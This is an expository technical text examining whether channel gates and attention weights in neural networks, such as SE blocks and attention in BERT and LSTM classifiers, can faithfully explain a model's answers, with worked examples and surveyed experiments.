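Other studies give a network an explicit instruction but set the gains by training. Son and Mishra used a label (vehicle or animal) to select their network's gates, and trained these gates while keeping all other weights fixed. On grey versions of the CIFAR-10 images, the gates raised accuracy from 44.9% to 50.0%, and the share of answers in the right category rose from 83.0% to 98.2%.

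However, the label came from the correct answer, so the gated network had information that the ungated one lacked. We could use the same label without gates by forbidding answers from the wrong category. This would affect the 17% of pictures for which the ungated network chose such an answer, and it would match the gated network's accuracy if the ungated network then classified 30% of those pictures correctly. The experiment shows that a network can use the label through its gates, but not that gating is a particularly good way to use it.

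*The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a similar design for VGG-16, with a separate set of attention weights for each target class and each strength of attention.

An instruction can also be an example. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, trained networks to follow one voice among several. The network first hears two seconds of a person speaking, then a mixture of that person and other sounds, and has to report the word that the person says in the middle of the mixture. At each stage of the network, a feature's gate is

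g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) / (1 + exp(−θ₂(m − θ₃))),

where m is the feature's average activity during the first recording. Training sets θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, which all features at a stage share. This is a sigmoid with an adjustable minimum, slope and threshold. It resembles the version of the SE block in which each gate is the sigmoid of its own map's average, except that the average comes from a different recording than the one the gates multiply.

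A high gate in this network therefore means that the feature was active when the person spoke alone. The feature does not necessarily help to separate this person from the others. Two similar voices activate many of the same features, and the gates let both voices through. Consistent with this, both the networks and human listeners reported the wrong speaker's words more often when the two speakers were of the same sex.

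Griffith and colleagues put gates at every stage, but the network's response to the mixture became clearly more similar to its response to the chosen voice only in the late stages, so the location of the gates did not show where selection took place. A version with gates only at the last stage still did not reproduce human performance. It performed no better when the voices came from different locations, whereas people do considerably better.

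In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026) let training determine even more. Their network processes an image several times, and a pathway from its top back to its early layers produces maps that multiply the features on the next pass. In one task, they tell the network which digit to look for. In another, an arrow points to one of eight digits, and they train the network only on the class of that digit. The network learned to highlight the arrow first and then the digit, and it classified 99% of the digits correctly.

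The network attended to the arrow without being instructed to. Salehi and colleagues suggest that it learned to treat arrows and digits as different kinds of object. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the maps. They also list multiplicative gain among the brain-like properties their network develops. This is less surprising than their other results because the design already multiplies features by attention maps.

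### Imposed gains and learned gates

These studies differ in who or what determines the goal and the individual values.

| Gains | Source of the goal | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay and Miller, by tuning | a category that the researchers choose | a formula applied to measured preferences |
| Son and Mishra | a category label | training |
| Griffith and colleagues | a recording of a voice | a learned function of that recording |
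| SE block | only the task the network trains on | a learned function of the image itself |

We can say what each number in the first row means. At β = 0.75, a gain of 1.6 for toasters means that the map's average response to toasters is 0.8 standard deviations above its overall average. But knowing exactly what the gain meant did not tell Lindsay and Miller whether it would help. They had to measure its effect, which depended on the layer.

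When a label sets the gates, we know the purpose of the gate vector as a whole, but not why training gave a particular channel a gate of 0.3. In an SE block, even the whole vector has no stated purpose. A high gate might belong to a feature that supports the answer, one that rules out an alternative, or one that just has small activations.

Nobody chose the gate of 0.9 for channel 1 in the three-channel network, so there is no original instruction against which to check our interpretation of it. We can still measure its effect on the score for "dog" by replacing it with another value, just as Fox and colleagues multiplied and divided by their gains.

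## What a gate value does and does not determine

In the three-channel network, the score for "dog" is a plain sum, so we can calculate what each channel adds to it. A channel's contribution is

contribution = g × u × w,

where g is its gate, u its pooled activation and w its readout weight.

| Channel | Gate g | Activation u | Weight w | Contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
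| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 2.00 | 58% |

The three channels' contributions to the score are in the reverse order of their gates. Channel 3 has the lowest gate but supplies more than half of the score, because its activation is ten times that of channel 1 and its readout weight is twice as large. The order would be reversed even if the readout weights were equal, since the gated activations are 0.9, 1.0 and 2.0.

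A gate determines what fraction of an activation gets through, here 90%, 50% and 20%, but not how large the resulting value is. Without gates the score would be 12.5. The gates remove 9.05 points, 8 of them from channel 3. The network suppresses channel 3 the most, but it still contributes the most to the score. The score is also most sensitive to channel 3's gate, the lowest of the three. Raising a gate by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the score for channel 1, 0.2 for channel 2 and 1.0 for channel 3.

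A channel's contribution also depends on the class. Suppose the network has a second readout for "cat", with the same gates but weights (2, 1, −0.1). The contributions to that score are 1.8, 1.0 and −0.2, so channel 1 now contributes most and channel 3 slightly lowers the score. An ImageNet classifier uses one gate vector for all 1,000 class scores, and a single ranking of the channels will rarely be right for all of them.

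This calculation works only because the readout is linear. For a channel in an earlier layer, the path to the score passes through ReLUs, more filters and more gates, so the channel's effect depends on the activity of the others.

### Weight and vector length in softmax attention

The numbers in the three-channel network are arbitrary, but real models also apply low multipliers to large signals. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in the softmax attention of BERT, an early transformer language model, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. In their notation, token j adds the vector α_ij f(x_j) to a head's output at position i, where α_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the token's value vector multiplied by the output matrix. They compared the length of this vector, α_ij × ‖f(x_j)‖, with the weight alone.

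Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a paragraph, and that changing these weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the separator's vectors are short, so it adds little to the output despite its large weights. For this token, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the token that opens each passage and −0.25 for commas and full stops.

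For all other tokens the correlation was only −0.06, so the weights are not systematically misleading for ordinary words. The lengths in a typical head vary only moderately, with a standard deviation of 22% of their average. But in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with equal weights could differ by a factor of 13 in how much they add.

BERT also seems to use vector length to reduce the influence of common words. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75). The attention weights alone don't show this effect, because a word's average weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06).

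Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If two tokens add (3, 0) and (−3, 0.5), each vector is long, but their sum is only (0, 0.5). Length also leaves out how later layers use the result, just as combining the gate with the activation in the three-channel network leaves out the readout weight.

### The same function with different gates

A channel's gate and readout weight affect the score only through their product, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. If channel 3 had a gate of 0.8 and a readout weight of 0.25, it would contribute 0.8 × 10 × 0.25 = 2, as before. The gates would be (0.9, 0.5, 0.8) instead of (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). Channel 3's gate would rank second instead of last, but the score for "dog" would not change.

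In general, we can multiply a channel's gate by any positive number k that keeps the gate at or below 1, and cancel the change by dividing every weight applied to the channel by k. We can also multiply the weights of the filter that produces the feature map by k, which multiplies every value in the map by k, and cancel that by dividing the gate by k.

The value of a static gate has no meaning apart from the weights around it, because rescaling those weights can exactly offset a change in the gate on every input. For example, if you insert a gate of 0.3 on one channel of a network without gates and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by 0.3, the network behaves identically.

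If we multiply an input-dependent gate by 4 on every photo and divide the readout weight by 4, the network still computes exactly the same function. But the new gates have to come from a sigmoid, which may not be able to produce them. The table shows the scores that the new gates would need for three photos.

| Photo | Gate | Score | Gate × 4 | Score needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
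| first | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| second | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 1.79 |
| third | 0.02 | −3.89 | 0.08 | −2.44 | 1.45 |

The required change differs from photo to photo, and adding a constant to the scores doesn't give the right values for all three, even if the scores are also multiplied by a constant. An SE block could therefore usually only approximate the new gates. The approximation is good when all the gates are small, because the sigmoid is then close to eˢ, and multiplying a gate by 4 is nearly the same as adding ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to its score. The exchange fails altogether if any photo has a gate above 0.25, because the new gate would have to be greater than 1.

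The rescaling argument therefore shows that networks can compute the same function with different gate sizes, though training may be more likely to produce some versions than others. Rescaling does not change the ratio between a channel's gates on two photos. Channel 3's gate is twice as high on the first photo as on the second in both versions (0.20 against 0.10, and 0.80 against 0.40). Comparing a channel's gates across inputs is thus safer than comparing them with other channels' gates.

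Two networks that compute the same function can also compute different functions after one training step. Suppose channel 3's gate is a directly learned number that doesn't depend on the input, and a step raises the channel's contribution by changing the gate and the weight by 0.01 times the contribution's slope with respect to each. With a gate of 0.2 and a weight of 1, the slopes are 10 and 2, so the new values are 0.3 and 1.02, and the contribution rises from 2 to 3.06. With a gate of 0.8 and a weight of 0.25, the slopes are 2.5 and 8, so the new values are 0.825 and 0.33, and the contribution rises only to 2.72.

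Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*. Multiplying a channel's scale factor by α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves the output unchanged, but it divides the factor's gradient by α and multiplies the weights' gradient by α. This implies that a large α makes the weights learn faster than the factor, although the paper states the opposite. In the example, too, the weight moves more in the version with the larger gate. Starting values and step sizes can therefore influence a network's final gates, and neither is related to how important a channel is.

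### What normalisation and penalties change

Statisticians have long known a version of this problem. In a regression that predicts weight from height, the coefficient is 100 times as large if height is in metres instead of centimetres, so they put variables on a common scale before comparing coefficients. Ye and colleagues point out that researchers who rank the parts of a neural network by size often skip this step.

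Many image networks contain layers that do something similar. Batch normalisation takes each channel's activations over a batch of training images, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation s, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ × (u − μ) / s + β.

*Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li et al., 2017) uses γ to decide which channels to remove from a network. The reasons it gives for using γ instead of a new factor also apply to static gates.

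- In a network without normalisation, the size of a channel's scale factor is not a meaningful measure of importance, because the convolution weights can grow while the factor shrinks.
- A factor placed before batch normalisation has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.
- A factor placed after batch normalisation follows γ directly, so the channel has two factors in a row and only their product matters.

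The third case applies to SE blocks in a ResNet, where the gate usually comes right after a normalisation layer. If a channel's gate is always about 0.5, doubling the layer's γ and β for that channel gives about the same output as keeping them unchanged and setting the gate to 1.

Normalisation fixes the scale of the signal that γ multiplies, but not the weights applied to the result. Ye and colleagues argue that normalising the next layer as well avoids this problem. That is true if all the channels in a layer grow by the same factor, because the next normalisation cancels it, but not if only one channel grows. Multiplying one channel's γ and β by 4 and dividing the weights applied to that channel by 4 leaves the sums that enter the next normalisation unchanged. So two channels in the same layer can swap places in a ranking by γ without any change in the network's output.

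Penalties can remove this remaining freedom. Liu and colleagues add λ × Σ|γ| to the training error, which pushes the scale factors towards zero. They also use weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights. Without it, training could reduce the first penalty simply by shrinking every factor and enlarging the weights after it to compensate.

Suppose a channel has a factor g and one outgoing weight w, and the task requires g × w = 0.2. If the total penalty is g + w², it is smallest at g ≈ 0.43 and w ≈ 0.46. For a channel that needs a product of only 0.02, it is smallest at g ≈ 0.09 and w ≈ 0.22. The factors now rank the channels by the product each needs, but their values are still partly arbitrary. If we double the penalty on g, the first channel's factor falls from 0.43 to 0.34, although its product is still 0.2.

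In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the scale factors of an image network called VGGNet were spread fairly evenly without the penalty, but nearly all were close to zero with the penalty at λ = 0.0001. They then removed the 70% of channels with the smallest factors and trained the smaller network further. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.20%, compared with 6.34% for the original. Small factors were a good guide to which channels this network could do without, but only after training with a penalty designed for that purpose, and with further training to repair any damage from removing them. An ordinary SE block has no penalty on its gates, so we cannot assume that its low gates mark dispensable channels.

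### Do trained gates depend on the input?

An SE block can compute different gates for each image, but training does not force it to. If a channel's gate is nearly the same for all images, it is effectively static, and the rescaling argument applies to it in full.

In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu and colleagues compared gate values across image classes in a trained ResNet-50 with SE blocks. They chose four ImageNet classes that look very different (goldfish, pug, plane and cliff) and averaged the gates over 50 validation images of each. They then plotted these averages for 50 channels from several blocks, together with the average over all 1,000 classes.

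The four curves were very similar in the early layers and separated with depth. The gates differed clearly between classes in the last block of the third group of layers (out of four) and the first block of the fourth. In the next block most gates were close to 1, so the gating changed almost nothing. In the final block the curves again had a similar shape for all classes and differed only modestly in scale, which the classifier that follows could compensate for. Hu and colleagues also plotted the spread within the goldfish and plane classes and found that gates varied between images of the same class, particularly in the later layers.

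Hu and colleagues infer that different classes probably share the same important channels in the early layers. The plots support only the narrower claim that the classes share similar gates there. The channels' activations and contributions can still differ greatly between a goldfish and a plane.

In *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) also studied a ResNet-50 with SE blocks trained on ImageNet. They plotted the gates in a grid with one row per image and one column per channel. The grid showed vertical stripes because gates differed between channels but were nearly the same for every image within a channel. The standard deviations within channels were close to zero, even though the activations entering the blocks varied widely between images.

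Huang and colleagues found the same stripes with other networks, other ways of computing channel gates, and other tasks, including object detection. In a training run of 100 passes through the data, most channel gates had nearly stopped changing after 30 passes, when the learning rate was first cut. Gates over positions still varied from image to image.

They have no theory of why this happens, but they suggest that the constant gates reflect what photographs in a data set have in common, such as an object near the centre. As evidence, they show that heatmaps of the image regions that influence the networks' answers are, on average, brightest near the centre. This evidence does not fit the claim well, because a channel gate multiplies every position equally and cannot favour the centre. A better explanation would be that the same features are useful across photographs, wherever in the image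 they occur.

### Folding a constant gate into the network

If a gate is constant, the network does not need it once training is over. A convolutional filter K_c with an added constant b_c turns the input x into K_c ∗ x + b_c, where ∗ stands for sliding the filter over the input. Multiplying by a constant gate gives

g_c × (K_c ∗ x + b_c) = (g_c K_c) ∗ x + g_c b_c.

The right-hand side is an ordinary convolution with a rescaled filter and constant. For example, the vertical-edge filter with rows (−1, 0, 1) gives a response of 3 to a sharp edge, and a gate of 0.5 reduces this to 1.5. A filter with rows (−0.5, 0, 0.5) gives 1.5 without a gate. Batch normalisation can absorb the gate in the same way, by replacing γ and β with g_c × γ and g_c × β.

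We can also fold a gate into the weights that follow it. If the three-channel network used the same gates for every photo, we could remove them, set the readout weights to (0.45, 0.5, 0.2), and still get 3.45. The network's output for each photo would not change, but there would be no attention vector left to interpret.

Huang and colleagues built a training method on this. They keep the small network that computes the gates but feed it a learned vector instead of feature-map averages, so it produces the same gates for every image. After training, they fold the gates into the network. On one benchmark, ordinary SE blocks slowed a 164-layer ResNet from 1,944 to 1,469 images per second, while the folded version ran at 1,942.

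The table compares the ImageNet accuracy of these constant gates with that of ordinary SE gates, using figures from Wang and colleagues' paper on efficient channel attention.

| Network | Constant gates: accuracy without → with (%) | Input-dependent gates: accuracy without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 → 76.70 | 75.20 → 76.71 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.06 → 77.79 | 76.83 → 77.62 |

The final accuracies are close, but the ResNet-50 networks without gates differ by almost a point because they were trained separately. Constant gates improve ResNet-50 less than half as much as SE gates do, and improve ResNet-101 nearly as much. Comparisons within a single set of experiments are more reliable.

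Huang and colleagues provide a few of these, and Xie, Ma and colleagues (2020) provide others in *GPCA*, which has a different design that computes gates from the correlations between channels. They assume that gate values represent the importance of the channels, so they model them with a probability distribution used for proportions. In one test, they learned the mean and variance of each channel's score directly instead of computing them from the feature maps, so neither depended on the image.

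| Network and test | Source | No gates | Gates learned without the input | Gates computed from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | Huang and colleagues | 74.32 | 75.23 | 75.38 |
| ResNet-101 with SE, object detection | Huang and colleagues | 39.0 | 40.2 | 40.5 |
| ResNet-101 with ECA, object detection | Huang and colleagues | 39.0 | 40.5 | 40.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Xie and colleagues | 93.52 | 94.31 | 94.93 |
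| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Xie and colleagues | 71.88 | 72.36 | 73.93 |
| ResNet-34, a subset of ImageNet | Xie and colleagues | 78.08 | 78.34 | 80.14 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels | Xie and colleagues | 47.75 | 47.37 | 49.58 |

(The detection rows give average precision, which measures how well the network finds and outlines objects, and the others give accuracy. Both run from 0 to 100.)

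In Huang and colleagues' experiments, constant gates achieve 80% to 88% of the improvement. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, gates learned without the input achieve a little over half at best, and on the small ImageNet pictures ResNet-18 does slightly worse with them than with no gates. Huang and colleagues' constant vector is the output of a small network with many weights, while Xie and colleagues learn the number for each channel directly. Xie and colleagues' full design may also make better use of the input than an SE block does. Constant gates can evidently provide much of the benefit of some channel-attention designs, but there is no general figure for how much.

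As with static gates in language models, the benefit probably comes from a change in how training proceeds. An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. They placed two constant gate vectors in a row, which are equivalent to a single constant vector because the two gates on each channel multiply. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 still rose from 75.36% with one vector to 75.87% with two, then fell to 75.22% with four. If these small differences are real, they can only come from training.

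Huang and colleagues think that constant gates make training less sensitive to noise. When they disturbed every normalisation layer by halving its normalised signal and adding 0.5, a ResNet without gates reached 35.77% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while one with constant gates reached 72.18%. This disturbance is far stronger than the noise in ordinary training. If the gates serve to damp noise, a low gate value may reflect a need to stabilise the network at that point rather than uninformative features.

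### How far the two findings conflict

In a ResNet-50 with SE blocks on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues found gates that depend on the class, while Huang and colleagues found gates that hardly depend on the image. Comparing the results layer by layer removes much of this disagreement. Hu and colleagues found nearly the same gates for every class in the early layers, and a block whose gates are all close to 1 would also produce stripes. The remaining conflict is in the blocks in between, where Hu and colleagues' class averages clearly differed.

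Both can be right even there, because they show the gates on different scales. Stripes appear in a grid whenever the differences between channels are much larger than the differences between images. Suppose one channel's gate is 0.10 for goldfish and 0.14 for planes, while other channels have gates anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. The values 0.10 and 0.14 look alike in a grid of colours, but the gap is visible in a plot of class averages, and it means the gate lets through 1.4 times as much of the channel's activity for planes as for goldfish.

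Variation in a gate can matter even when its standard deviation is near zero. In the three-channel network, a shift of 0.03 in a gate changes the score by 0.015 for channel 1 but by 0.3 for channel 3, which is about 9% of a score of 3.45. To judge whether the variation matters, we would need to know how much it changes the output. Huang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't measure this, because they come from new networks trained with constant gates, where the other weights could adapt. A more direct test would be to fix the gates of a trained SE network at their averages and measure how much accuracy it loses.

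The class-by-class evidence is also limited, because it covers only 50 channels from each block and four classes, which were chosen to be different from each other. Gates might differ between pugs and goldfish but not between two breeds of dog.

The two findings both suggest comparing each gate with its usual value when explaining a single answer. Suppose the average gates of the three-channel network over many photos were (0.9, 0.25, 0.2). For the photo with gates (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), only channel 2 would differ from its average, at twice the usual value. We could multiply the readout weights by the averages and keep the relative gains (1, 2, 1) as the gates. These ratios don't change when we rescale gates and weights. They show how the network treated this photo differently from others, but not what each channel contributed.

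### Different training runs

Even a gate that varies with the input may reflect an accident of training. We can check this by training the same design several times from different random starting weights and comparing the results. In *AnySleep*, Grieger, Raskob and colleagues (2026) did this with a network that uses recordings from electrodes on the scalp and near the eyes to divide a night's sleep into stages such as dreaming and deep sleep.

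AnySleep has 13 attention modules at different depths. Here, a "channel" is the signal from one electrode, not a feature map. Each module averages a channel's features over time, computes one score from them and applies a softmax across the channels. Because the weights come from a softmax rather than sigmoid gates, they are only indirectly comparable to those in SE blocks.

Grieger and colleagues trained the network three times and measured the average weights on 614 recordings that all contained the same four channels: one from near an eye and one each from the front, the middle and the back of the head. The weights differed between runs. At a given depth, one network might give the most weight to the eye channel and another to a scalp channel. In some of the deeper modules, a single channel received up to 88% of the weight on average. Yet the three networks performed almost equally well.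 The average score on recordings from clinics and studies outside the training data was 0.777 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.012 on any of these data sets.

In all three runs, though, the four channels received similar weights when averaged over the 13 modules. The networks seem to use all the electrodes but combine them at different depths. The design makes this easy because a signal can enter the later layers through any module.

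Grieger and colleagues describe the weights as specifying each channel's relevance to sleep staging. But the weights in single modules differ between runs, and they should agree if they reflected a fact about sleep staging. This disagreement is evidence against reading a weight of 88% as a discovery about the brain. The weight could still correctly describe what one module does in one trained network, since three networks can solve the same problem in three ways.

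Even this comparison is difficult for gates on feature maps, because channel 17 of an image network may respond to fur after one training run and to wheels after another, whereas the electrode at the back of the head is the same in every run. A researcher would have to match up the filters from different runs before comparing their gates, and some filters may have no counterpart.

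## What would make a gate an explanation

People who use gates or attention weights to explain a model's answer usually plot the values and look for the highest ones. Such a plot can be convincing even when it misrepresents the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can be one without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

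Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't help either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have no connection to the model's reasoning.

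The statement "the model attends to X" can mean at least four things:

- the network passes X on at a high gain;
- X changes the output, which would be different without it;
- X carries information that the output needs, even if the same information is also available elsewhere;
- a person would point to X as the reason for the answer.

Any two of these can come apart.

| True of X | Not true of X | Example |
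|---|---|---|
| high gain | changes the output | A channel has a gate of 0.95 but a readout weight of 0. |
| carries needed information | high gain | Only one channel responds to stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses. Its gate is 0.02, but the next layer multiplies it by 50. |
| high gain | a person would point to it | Guha Roy and colleagues found high position gates on the skull, which counts as background in their task. |
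| changes the output | carries needed information | A channel has the same activation on every photo. Removing it shifts the score, but it cannot help to tell photos apart. |
| a person would point to it | changes the output | A review calls a film "terrible", "boring" and "awful". Without "terrible", the model still classifies it as negative. |
| carries needed information | a person would point to it | A network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. |

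A gate value is the gain, so by definition it describes the gain faithfully. It may or may not also show what changes the output or what information is needed to produce that output.

### The argument for reading gates as importance

People rarely spell out the argument, but it seems to be this:

1. A gate multiplies its feature.
2. The smaller the multiplier, the less the network uses the feature.
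3. Therefore, gates rank features by importance.

Premise 1 is true of channels, but a channel may not match the feature that people have in mind, and in a ResNet the gate does not act on the skip connection. It is still true that the gate scales what a unit adds to a channel, but we can't conclude anything about fur or wheels from this until someone has established what the channel responds to.

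Premise 2 is weaker. Rescaling the surrounding weights can change a gate's value without changing the output. Gates may also do nothing except even out differences in activation size between features. Suppose three channels have activations of 1, 2 and 10 and gates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.08. All three gated activations are 0.8, so with equal readout weights the channels contribute equally, although the first gate is ten times the third. Qiu and colleagues' language model similarly produces large attention outputs and then shrinks them.

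Comparing each gate with its own usual value, instead of with other gates, doesn't answer the objection if the gate offsets changes in its channel's activation. If the third channel's activation is 5 on another photo and its gate rises to 0.16, the gated activation is still 0.8. It is better to test whether a channel's gate falls when its activation rises. If it doesn't, the objection does not apply to that channel.

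A gate near 0 can also determine the answer. Suppose a network computes a score for "no animal in this photo". One channel has an activation of 4 on every photo and a readout weight of 1, and its gate is σ(4 − 8a), where a is the average of another map that responds to animals. For an empty meadow, a is 0, the gate is 0.98 and the channel adds 3.93 to the score. For a photo of a cow, a is 1, the gate is 0.02 and the channel adds 0.07. The score drops by 3.86 because the gate closes, yet ranking the channels by gate value would put this one near the bottom for the cow photo.

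The gate explains the answer in this case only if we know that it is usually open on photos without animals. The explanation is the change in the gate, because a channel that never matters could also have a gate value of 0.02.

A feature can still influence the output when its gate is closed, because an SE block computes its gates from the ungated maps. In the earlier example with four channels, a change in channel 3 alone lowered channel 1's gate, and it would have done so whatever the value of channel 3's own gate. So if a lower gate means "less use" of a feature, it means less use only along the direct path through the feature's own gated map, not along the path through the other channels' gates.

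*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) points out that weights cannot show whether a feature supports an answer or counts against it if they are never negative. Liu, Li and colleagues removed the part of the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident, as it should if that part supported the answer. They tried several explanation methods on six tasks, and the worst were those that cannot express a negative effect, such as raw attention weights. Multiplying the weights by their gradients helped a lot.

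Gates have the same limitation, since channel 3 in the three-channel network has one gate but opposite effects on "dog" and "cat". If we take importance to mean only the size of an effect, we have to look up its direction separately, and the gate is no longer the whole explanation.

A ranking also makes sense only if each feature has an importance of its own. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes cases where two components do the same job. Removing either one has little effect, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both has a large effect. A single ranking can't show that each component matters when the other is missing.

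The best overall reply is that opening gates on useful features and closing them on harmful ones can reduce the training loss. High gates might therefore go with importance in practice, even though nothing guarantees it. This kind of claim fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view of explanation. They argue that every explanation simplifies the model, so someone can always find a counterexample, and that we should ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or input.

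We could also measure how strongly the decision responds to each gate instead of reading the gate's value. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) does this for the gates of an LSTM in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

### The debate about softmax attention

Researchers have tested the same inference, that a high weight means high importance, on softmax attention. The early experiments mostly used text classifiers in which an LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. Attention averages these vectors, and a final layer classifies the average.

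Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They first compared the weights with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and only about 0.1 on messages about hockey or baseball. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it rose to about 0.65 on both.

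Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Randomly shuffling this review's weights typically changed the output by 0.006. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these records reveal the diagnosis, and shuffling the weights changed the predictions considerably.

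Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that attend to sentences, zeroing the highest weight left the prediction unchanged for roughly 86% to 91% of documents. They also compared this with zeroing a randomly chosen weight. When only one of the two changed the prediction, it was usually the highest weight, so the weights were somewhat informative.

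They also removed items one after another until the prediction changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. In each of their 16 models with an encoder, documents where ranking by gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those where ranking by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Without an encoder, ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. Both papers suggest that this is because an LSTM mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so a weight on the vector for "waste" also applies to information from other words.

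Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raise two objections to Jain and Wallace. First, a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and replacing them one text at a time disconnects them from that part. Second, an explanation is not false just because another one exists.

They also trained models with uniform weights to test whether the task needs attention at all. They gave the trained weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation, to see whether the weights point to useful words. Finally, they trained an adversarial model to match the original's predictions while its attention weights differed as much as possible. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

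| Data set | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

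Uniform weights lowered the score by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts, including the one about hockey and baseball. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded these tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Their objection weakens some of Jain and Wallace's most striking results.

The adversarial models are harder to dismiss. One of them did as well as the original on IMDb, scoring 0.905, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. The simple model did poorly when given these weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that ordinary training learns something meaningful. The result suggests that ordinary weights tend to fall on informative words. But the adversarial LSTM presumably moved the information to the positions it attends to, so its weights may accurately show which positions it uses and still be useless to a model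 that sees one word at a time. The test is therefore better evidence that highly weighted words carry information than that the original model's answer depended on them.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) shows that attention over a single text has the same form as a gating unit, with softmax in place of the sigmoid. The paper concludes that the attention weights therefore give no reason for the prediction. This follows only if we already know that gates explain nothing.

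Their experiments are more informative. Training with uniform weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on IMDb but by 41.8 points on SNLI, where a model decides how two sentences relate. SNLI accuracy fell to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. It fell this far because the second sentence reaches their model's classifier only through the attention weights, so uniform weights hide it completely. Like the closing gate in the cow example, these weights carry information themselves. The result shows that the model depends on its attention weights, but not that the words with the highest weights explain the answer.

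They also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. On IMDb, raters found them relevant in 84% of reviews with the original weights and 12% with shuffled ones. Shuffling lowered the model's accuracy only from 91% to 84%, so the model could mostly do without the weights that people found plausible.

### What carries over to gates

Some of these results depend on the weights summing to 1. Suppose two features both have the value 5, and their softmax weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The output is 5, and it stays 5 with any other weights that sum to 1, or if we remove the first feature and rescale the second weight to 1. If 0.6 and 0.4 are instead gates on two channels with the value 5 and readout weights of 1, the score is also 5, but removing the first channel lowers it to 2, and raising both gates to 0.9 increases it to 9. An LSTM tends to make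 the word vectors in a text similar, so averaging may explain part of why shuffling the weights changed the output so little. Gates don't have to sum to 1, so the same result for gates would need a different explanation.

The point that other weights can produce the same output does apply to gates. In the three-channel network, gates of (0.1, 0.9, 0.16) give the same "dog" score, 3.45, as the original (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). This is also possible with many classes, since a linear readout from 2,048 gated channels to 1,000 classes leaves at least 1,048 independent ways to adjust the gates without changing any score. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection also applies, because the small network that computes the gates may be unable to produce these alternatives.

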